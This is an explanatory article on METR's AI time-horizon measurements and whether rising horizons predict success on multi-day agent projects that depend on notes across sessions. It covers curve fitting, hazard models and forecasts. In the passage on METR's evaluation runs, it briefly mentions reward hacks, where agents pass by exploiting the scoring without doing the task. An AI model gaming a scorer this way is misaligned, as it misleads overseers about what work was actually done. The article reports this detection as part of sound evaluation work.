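# Do growing AI task horizons predict success on multi-day work that depends on notes?

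## What is a time horizon, and what is multi-session work?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley group that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the longest horizon of any released model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR's latest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). A press account of them, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts the best models' horizon at about one human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

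A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a project that lasts for days usually produces more. The software around the model then has to divide the work into sessions, each starting from the files, summaries and notes that earlier ones left. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, so a trend measured on them may not hold for projects that depend on such notes.

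### A migration in many sessions

Suppose a company wants to move its billing software from an old database to a new one. A competent engineer new to the code would need four weeks, or 160 hours. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours as a month, so this is roughly a one-month task on their scale. The company gives the job to an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and reading their results before it takes the next step. The software around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It gives the model its tools, manages the text the model receives, and starts new stretches of work.

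At any step, the model can take into account only the text in its context window. During the migration, this text includes the company's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and any error messages. According to *Agent Harness Design*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, long-running agents are liable to exceed a single window, and a four-week migration would very probably do so many times. A session is the work an agent does within one context, and it ends when the scaffold clears or replaces that context.

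The scaffold can replace the long context with a summary to continue the same run, which engineers call compaction. It can also start again with an empty context and rely on notes. Notes are anything the agent has written outside its context for later sessions to read, such as a progress file, a list of open problems or stored memories. A handover is the move from one session to the next, whether through notes, a summary or the files the work has produced.

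How much a handover matters depends on the task. Suppose that in its third session the agent discovers that invoices from before 2015 have no currency field and are all in Canadian dollars, and it converts the first tables accordingly. In the twentieth session, it reaches the module that produces yearly reports from the same invoices. If the currency rule isn't in the notes, the agent may spend an hour finding it again, or it may assume US dollars and produce wrong totals that no test catches. The migration is therefore a multi-session task, meaning one whose later sessions depend on something learned or decided in earlier ones. Correcting the spelling in forty unrelated manuals would not be a multi-session task in this sense, even if it took many sessions.

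### How METR derives a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. In the original paper, for example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. If a task has no usable human time, METR's researchers estimate one.

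These task lengths are rough. METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The length also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The engineer who needs 160 hours for the migration is therefore someone new to the billing system, and a colleague who had maintained it for years might finish far sooner. Such errors affect the estimated horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times at every step of the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by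 a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Next, the agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study), and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Tasks with a graded score get a threshold that represents human performance. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of human time. With *t* for the human time of a task, the curve is

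S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* and *b* are two numbers that the fit chooses separately for each agent. METR writes the same curve as a logistic function of b(log h − log t). When *t* equals *h*, the fraction t/h is 1 and S is one half, whatever the value of *b*. So *h* is the 50% time horizon, the human task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The slope *b* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

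Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

If an agent has h = 40 hours and b = 0.8, its 80% horizon is 40 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 7 hours, because 1/p − 1 is 1/4 at a success rate of 80% and 1/b is 1.25. This agent has a 50% horizon of one working week, but it can reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a working day. Its 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is in line with the four- to six-fold difference for models in the original study.

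For the migration, *t/h* is 4, and the curve predicts a success rate of about 25%. If *h* doubled to 80 hours and *b* stayed the same, the predicted rate would rise to 36%. Another doubling would raise it to 50%. To reach 80% on a 160-hour task, the agent would need a 50% horizon of roughly 900 hours, which is four and a half doublings from the original 40.

The 25% is a prediction for tasks of this length in general, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The company could therefore run its agent on the migration four times and get four failures,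 if the migration includes something the agent cannot do.

The curve also has only two parameters, so failures on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to remove its failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. For this reason, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about the method's limits, warned against treating the 80% horizon as an independent measurement.

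### Human time, running time and number of sessions

Kwa describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The 40 hours in a 40-hour horizon are therefore a measure of task difficulty, based on how long a human would take. METR rejects the common reading that the agent can work alone for 40 hours.

When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR explains that they take fewer actions, often write in one attempt code that would take a person several, and need to look up less. It does not publish running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's setup. The scaffold alone can lengthen them. In a web design experiment at Anthropic, one agent built a page and another criticised it, and this cycle repeated 5 to 15 times, so full runs took up to four hours.

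The number of sessions is another separate quantity, which depends on how quickly text fills the context window and when the scaffold starts a new context. Some scaffolds also open a new context for a side task, such as searching documentation, and bring back only the result. The invented figures below show how much the quantities can differ.

| Situation | Human time | Agent's running time | Sessions |
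|---|---|---|---|
| Migration, new session whenever the context is full | 160 hours | 32 hours | 16 |
| Migration, context window twice as large | 160 hours | 32 hours | 8 |
| Migration, faster hardware | 160 hours | 16 hours | 16 |
| Migration, new session for each of 40 modules | 160 hours | 32 hours | 40 |
| Ten-minute check of a server, every day for 30 days | 5 hours | 1 hour | 30 |

The server check takes 30 sessions over a month, but METR would not call it a long task if each check were independent. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. But if the checks are meant to detect a slow drift in the error rate, each check needs the earlier readings, and five hours of human work becomes a multi-session task with 29 handovers.

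### Soft and hard boundaries

Handovers differ in how much context they preserve. At a soft boundary, the scaffold compacts the context within a run by summarising the earlier history, and the same agent continues with the shortened version. At a hard boundary, the scaffold clears the context and starts a new session with only files and notes to go on. In the migration, an agent would normally still have a summary of its reasoning about the invoices after a soft boundary. After a hard boundary, it would have only a half-converted code base and a progress file, and would lose anything earlier sessions had not written down unless it could reconstruct it from the code.

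Hard boundaries worked better than soft ones for at least one of Anthropic's models. Its engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context. Compaction did not fix this, but starting a fresh session did, provided that the handover carried enough information for the next session to pick up the work. In their scaffold, one agent broke the product specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session. The habit had largely disappeared in the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole build as a single session with automatic compaction. The same kind of project went from hard boundaries to soft ones because the model had changed, so the number of hard boundaries depends on the model and its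 scaffold at least as much as on the task.

Both kinds of boundary require a decision about what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these decisions as irreversible in the usual designs and offers a partial solution, in which the scaffold stores a complete log of events outside the context window and the agent can fetch parts of it later. Anthropic calls this whole log, which may cover many contexts, a "session". The currency rule would still be in the log, but an agent with no hint that the rule exists would have little reason to look for it. Anthropic's earlier post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* called consistent progress across multiple context windows an open problem.

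None of this appears in the formula for S(t). Its only input is human time, so it predicts the same 25% for the migration whether the agent works through 8 sessions or 40, and whether summaries or bare files connect them. The prediction could still be right. METR runs its agents in real scaffolds with limits on text and time, and if a scaffold compacted the context during a measured run, the result already includes the effect of that soft boundary. Steps within METR's tasks also depend on each other. Its typical example of a task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But such a task isn't designed to require passing that knowledge through notes to a session that has nothing else.

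Projects at work often do require it. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real workplace tasks connect to other tasks and that their goals may change along the way. Kwa similarly notes that most human tasks lasting several months involve collaboration, while METR's tasks did not.

The question is whether growth in the time horizon predicts growth in success across many such boundaries. Agents might do worse on the migration than the curve suggests at every date, yet still improve at the pace of the trend. METR has found this sort of pattern across subject areas, with similar exponential growth from quite different starting points. Alternatively, each doubling of the horizon might bring a smaller gain on work that depends on notes than on work that fits into one context, and the gap would widen with every new model. A single measurement of today's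 agents on a long migration could not distinguish these cases.

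## How long are the tasks in the measured trend, and how fast is it rising?

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. The working-week horizon that the press reported in November 2026 is about forty times as long. Between those dates, METR changed its tasks twice because the models had begun to solve most of them. Its estimates became very uncertain whenever it had too few hard tasks.

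### From one hour to a working week

The first suite had about 170 tasks, drawn from three sets. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the shortest, 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest, research problems on which most experts can make progress given a full eight hours. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR used human time as a common scale. Agents also seemed to struggle with longer tasks, and according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they had more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

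Lee listed METR's figures for successive models in April 2026. The last row of the table adds the figure from the November press accounts.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours |

The task horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months. It then grew eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months.

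METR's own fits give a similar picture. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Its long-run trend combines the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest, with new estimates for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. METR had suspected a speed-up from the start, though *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the first evidence was six data points. The same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

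The doubling time of 3.6 months in Faisal's account of the November report is about 110 days. That is longer than 89 days, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't show that growth has slowed. METR acknowledged in January that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that a new suite slightly changes the quantity it estimates. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite and about 3 hours in Lee's list.

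METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the January suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. METR calculates its error bars by drawing tasks at random from the suite and refitting the curve, many times over. If a model fails only a handful of tasks, the result depends heavily on which of them are drawn. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

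These intervals make recent growth in the trend hard to estimate. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, reaching 40 hours by September took three doublings in seven months, but if it was 66 hours, there was no growth.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore needed longer tasks for the November report. Faisal takes the figure of a working week from The Information, a technology news site, and it is best treated as a round number. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which would mean a range of 20 to 80 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's internal index of model capability into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours. Such conversions are usually calibrated to METR's earlier horizons, so the agreement between the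 two estimates is only a weak check.

### Human times for long tasks

The longer a task is, the harder it is to measure how long people take to do it. If METR had three engineers complete each of thirty tasks as long as the database migration, they would need 14,400 hours in total, or about seven years of work for one person. The results would still be rough. If the errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of *n* attempts narrows the threefold margin of a single attempt to a factor of 3^(1/√n), which is 1.9 for three attempts.

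METR has therefore relied on estimates. Thomas Kwa, in his notes for METR, accepts his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longer tasks in the original suite had no measured human times. Kwa doesn't think this affects the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks cover a ten-thousandfold range of lengths. But Cunningham warned that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

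A calculation shows why both can be right. If METR had overestimated the length of every task above eight hours by a factor of two, a measured horizon of 40 hours would really be 20, which is one doubling fewer. Going from GPT-3.5's 30-second horizon to 40 hours takes about 12 doublings, so removing one would lengthen the average doubling time by only 9%. But a doubling time of 3.6 months means only 3.3 doublings in the past year, so removing one would lengthen that year's doubling time to 5.1 months.

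METR could also be underestimating horizons and their growth. It leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler took those failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. He could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, their fast times made those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This would lower the measured horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so real growth would be faster than the chart shows. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's choice of people more bluntly, calling them a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

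Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November tasks as more open-ended than the original ones and "estimated to take humans far longer". If most of these lengths are estimates, the 3.6-month doubling time depends on the researchers' judgement at the lengths that matter for multi-day work.

### Self-contained work for a newcomer

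By METR's rule, a long task has to be one piece of work that nobody can trivially split up, as in its debugging example. A thousand one-hour problems therefore don't count as a long task. Neither does searching ten million words for a few specific passages, because many readers could divide the text among themselves.

This rule brings the trend closer to multi-session work than a simple count of hours would. An agent that lost track of its earlier steps would fail such tasks, so rising horizons probably reflect some improvement in keeping track of them over a long task. But the rule covers how the steps depend on each other and doesn't specify where the agent keeps what it has learned. While debugging, an agent may have every failed repair in its context window until the end and never need to decide which ones to write down.

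METR also designs its tasks so that people with no knowledge of the project can do them. Its researchers advise thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

On a short task, the new hire is a fair match for the agent, since neither has any history with the project. But by the third week of the four-week migration, the engineer knows which tables in the billing system are unreliable and why she rejected her first design. Her 160 hours include the time it took to learn this once. An agent that starts each of sixteen sessions with an empty context has to recover that knowledge from notes and files, or spend time learning it again.

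Real projects differ from METR's tasks in other ways. Witkin quotes a list from the 2025 paper: computers score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish a single mistake. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For work that depends on notes, the most important difference may be that METR's tasks rarely punish a single mistake. An agent can often undo a mistake within a session while it still remembers making it. But if it records the mistake as a fact in a progress file, it will have little reason to doubt it in later sessions.

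The choice of tasks may also favour the models. Kwa explains that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to in one or two years. AI companies can train on almost any automatically scored task, and he thinks it is hard for METR to make its tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on. Models may therefore succeed more often on METR's suite than on other work, whether or not that work involves handovers.

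### What the runs did about context

METR's results page describes how it ran evaluations before the November tasks. The researchers first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. These scaffolds include ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool use; Triframe; and the coding products Claude Code and Codex. The researchers then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in total. In each run, the agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

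Afterwards they check whether the agent had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring without doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

The page does not mention compaction, cleared contexts or notes for later sessions. Claude Code and Codex can compact a long context on their own, so some runs may well have crossed soft boundaries, but METR gives no count. The page also does not describe any run that crossed a hard boundary. The restarts it mentions are repeated runs after METR's systems broke or a task needed fixing.

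The trend up to 16 hours therefore combines several kinds of progress. The horizon would rise if a newer model reasoned better or wrote better summaries when its context filled up, or if a newer scaffold kept more of the useful text. Growth in the horizon already includes growth in models' ability to work from summaries if they crossed many soft boundaries in METR's tests, but not if each successful run fitted into one context window. Without session counts, nobody can tell from the published horizons how much the successful runs relied on handovers.

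### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November report also covered work that is harder to score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The judgment on the designs doesn't show how close the best ones came to being useful, and two tasks are too few to establish a separate trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work was needed.

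One explanation for the gap is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to appear.

Writing good notes is partly a decision of this kind. No test checks whether the agent on the migration has recorded the rule about Canadian dollars, and leaving it out does no harm until seventeen sessions later. Progress on tasks with immediate tests may therefore be weaker evidence of better note-taking than of better coding. But a company could train agents to write good notes by scoring the whole project at the end, so the difficulty isn't necessarily permanent.

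### How far forecasters extend the trend

If growth stays exponential, the wait for a longer horizon depends only on the doubling time *T*. Starting from 40 hours, the best models reach a horizon of *H* hours after

T × log₂(H/40)

months. The table uses a working month of 167 hours and a working year of about 2,000.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
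|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days, the trend since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 13 months | 36 months |
| 3.6 months, the November press figure | 10-fold | 7 months | 20 months |
| 89 days, the trend since 2024 as of January 2026 | 17-fold | 6 months | 17 months |

The original study extended the long-run trend to predict a one-month horizon in about 2030. Kwa still considers this forecast and the slope behind it the study's most important results. If the horizon is 40 hours in late 2026, it would reach one month around the end of 2027, even at the old pace.

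Progress over the past year has outpaced more recent extrapolations. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half the press figure for November. The essay's author found a set of forecasts much too conservative only a month after making them. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if the trend held, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks.

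The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected much longer tasks in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. According to Naam's summary of the group's fast scenario, by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. Two months of work is three doublings beyond a 40-hour horizon, so at the November pace METR's measurements would be roughly eleven months behind that scenario.

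The group has nevertheless shortened its forecasts again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, in 2027. The most influential new evidence was METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

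The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these updates but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project on this point. Naam doubts that horizons on benchmarks carry over to work inside AI companies at all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October, agents succeeded on 46% of its internal research tasks of two to four hours.

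The forecasts also diverge because some people expect each doubling to come faster than the last. Kwa finds the argument for this good in principle. It holds that a fully general AI could work on a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a constant doubling time never leads to infinity. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after it took 10% less time, all the doublings together would take 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, the next ten alone would take about 57 months.

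Small assumptions like this dominate the results. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the task horizon is. Kwa reports that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists to settle its value. Neither the success curve nor the calculations above include a term for handovers between sessions, although an agent would normally need many more sessions for a project that takes months than for a task that takes hours.

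### Why a one-month horizon is hard to define

Kwa's first doubt about month-long horizons concerns the choice of tasks. METR hasn't precisely defined the population it draws tasks from, and different reasonable extensions to longer work could produce quite different trends. Among existing domains, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program on a screen, were already 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Kwa also says he still doesn't know why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, when price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours.

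The lack of collaboration in METR's tasks also makes long horizons hard to interpret. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI matches a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job without feedback. He thinks there is no right answer, since METR has no tasks with such feedback.

The four-week migration has the same ambiguity. Under one definition, a senior engineer reviews the work every Friday. If she knows that the old invoices are in Canadian dollars, she can catch the missing rule even when the agent's notes omit it. Under another, the agent gets its instructions on the first day and nobody looks at the result until the end. The code and the 160 hours could be the same in both cases, but only the second would test whether the agent's notes are sufficient without outside help.

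Even with a well-defined horizon, the company would not know which projects it can hand over. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, especially where failure has serious consequences and is hard to detect. A meaningful estimate of a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range. For tasks as long as the migration, one human attempt at each would take 48,000 hours in total.

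## Does the success curve tell us what happens when a task runs longer?

METR's success curve compares different tasks. The one-hour tasks are unrelated to the sixteen-hour ones, and METR never lengthens a task. The company with the billing migration wants to know how likely its agent is to get through all four weeks of one job if it often gets through the first. Several researchers have tried to answer such questions by reading the curve as the chance that an agent working on a single task hasn't yet failed after a given time.

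Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines run, centers on the hazard. For an agent, this is the rate at which surviving runs fail, per hour of human task time. If 1,000 runs get through the first 20 hours of a task and 17 fail in the next hour, the hazard at that point is 1.7% per hour. If S(t) is the share of runs that survive to *t*, the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls divided by its current value. METR records only whether a run passed, so researchers have to infer the hazard from the shape of the success curve.

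### A half-life for agents

The simplest hazard is a constant one. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fits METR's original data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. An agent's 50% horizon *h* is then its half-life, as with a radioactive atom:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

If the hazard is constant, meaning that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each hour of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A constant hazard would arise if a task were a chain of many subtasks, with the risk spread evenly over the hours, and any one failure ruined the whole task. Ord took the fit of the constant-hazard model to the data as indirect evidence that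 agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life also determines the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

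A constant hazard and METR's curve give very different predictions for the migration. The job takes 160 hours, which is four half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a 6% chance of success. The logistic curve with b = 0.8 predicts 25%. Both predict 50% at 40 hours, but their hazards differ. The constant hazard stays at 1.7% per hour. The logistic curve implies a hazard of b(1 − S)/t, where S is the chance of success on a task of t hours, and this falls from 2.0% per hour at hour 10 to 1.0% at hour 40 and 0.4% at hour 160.

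### Why the hazard seemed to fall

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from a constant hazard. It has a second parameter, here called *c*, for the direction in which the hazard moves:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^c)

The hazard is constant if *c* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *c* is less than 1, and rises if *c* is greater than 1, as it does for an ageing machine. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The models' values clustered around 0.6, which means that the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. For people the value was 0.37, which means a drop of about a third.

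The table gives the success rates that each curve predicts for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Curve | 10-hour task | 160-hour task | 640-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| METR's logistic curve, b = 0.8 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Weibull, c = 0.6, typical of agents | 74% | 20% | 3% |
| Weibull, c = 0.37, as for people | 66% | 31% | 14% |

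A lower *c* raises the success rate on very long tasks and reduces it on short ones. According to Ord, *c* has changed little as models improved. Newer models have a lower hazard at every point of a task, but their hazard falls no faster during the task than it did for older models. If this is right, agents could match people's 50% horizon and still do worse than people on projects many times that length.

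The data aren't enough to choose between the two falling curves. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. In the fits he discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. In the table, the two curves' predictions for a 640-hour task differ by a factor of almost four.

The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation of the curve, one that doesn't involve failures along the way. It treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's strength. In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one player beats another is the first player's score divided by the sum of both scores. If the agent's score is its horizon and the task's score is its length, the agent completes the migration with probability 40/(40 + 160), or 20%. This is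 METR's curve with b = 1. It fits the data about as well as the constant hazard does, but involves no claim about what happens during the task.

### Easy and hard tasks

A success curve can flatten in this way even if no task has a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 160 hours on the easy half of a test suite and 10 hours on the hard half, and its hazard stays constant throughout each task. At a length of 10 hours, the agent succeeds on 96% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. The overall rate falls to 45% at 40 hours and 25% at 160 hours, when almost all the successes are on easy tasks.

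The overall 50% horizon of this agent is 30 hours. A single constant hazard would give a success rate of 2.5% at 160 hours, but the observed rate is 25%. The gap arises because the successes at that length no longer include the hard tasks, so it is not evidence that the hazard falls during long tasks. Ord mentioned the possibility of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026) makes this point exact in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with a slope *b* of 1 or less. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty but the hazard within every task follows a Weibull curve with the same parameter *k*, a logistic curve with slope *b* can come from any *k* greater than or equal to *b*.

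For the agent with b = 0.8, the hazard within each task could therefore fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2), and the success curve would be exactly the same. Adding more tasks to the suite would not distinguish these cases. Zhao also simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, then fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fit gave a value of 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that had convinced Ord. The Weibull fits therefore don't show that agents become safer as a task goes on.

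### What repeated runs add

The success curve uses only an agent's average success rate over repeated runs of each task. Zhao's method also uses how often two runs of the same task both succeed.

In the suite of easy and hard tasks, a single run of a 40-hour task succeeds 45% of the time. If all 40-hour tasks were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 20% of the time. The actual rate is 36%, because an agent that passes an easy task once will probably pass it again. A single run of an 80-hour task also succeeds 36% of the time, because with a constant hazard, doubling a task's length doubles the total hazard, just as running the task twice does.

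If the hazard rises within tasks, the total hazard doubles in less than twice the task length. With k = 2, the rate of double success at 40 hours equals the rate of single success at 57 hours. If the hazard falls, with k = 0.8, the matching length is 95 hours. In general, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original, so comparing the two curves gives an estimate of 1/k. An estimate below 1 points to a rising hazard, and one above 1 to a falling hazard. Zhao proves that this test of direction works even if the hazard doesn't follow the Weibull form.

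METR has published run-level data for its original suite and the January 2026 suite. Zhao applied the method to both and defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had their entire 95% interval on the rising side.

| Runs and tasks included | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
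| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For the second row, Zhao compared runs that started in separate batches. Runs that METR launches together may share a fault, such as a broken server, and then fail together, which would look like a rising hazard under this method. For GPT-5 in the second release, the estimate of 1/k was 0.45, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.82. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 0.57, but the interval ran from 0.28 to just above 1. No model's interval was wholly on the falling-hazard side in any of the main analyses, though this doesn't prove that there is no falling hazard.

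The last row weakens the result considerably. When Zhao analysed the second release without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, no frontier model had a clearly rising hazard. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which may explain some of the change. But the median estimate across all qualifying models also moved towards a constant hazard, from 0.66 to 0.78, and it was 0.98 with only the tasks whose lengths were estimated. Zhao names errors in the human times and changes in the mix of tasks as possible causes, but has not established either.

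The method also depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Runs of the same task must be independent of each other, but even runs from separate batches could share a fault that lasted for weeks. The spread of difficulty must be the same for long tasks as for short ones. This is doubtful because the suite's shortest and longest tasks came from different sources, although leaving out the set of very short tasks didn't change the counts. METR must not have rerun tasks because of how earlier runs turned out, and the overall success curve must be logistic. Zhao didn't correct for testing many models in many ways, and the two releases share 155 tasks, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and reports checking the proofs and results afterward.

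### Is a long task a short one continued?

Even if all these assumptions hold, *k* describes the course of a single task only if we also make what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task that takes a person *t* hours behaves like the same process run for *t* hours. The first 40 hours of a 160-hour task would then be as risky as a complete 40-hour task of the same difficulty. METR's data don't include any task at two lengths, so they can't be used to check this.

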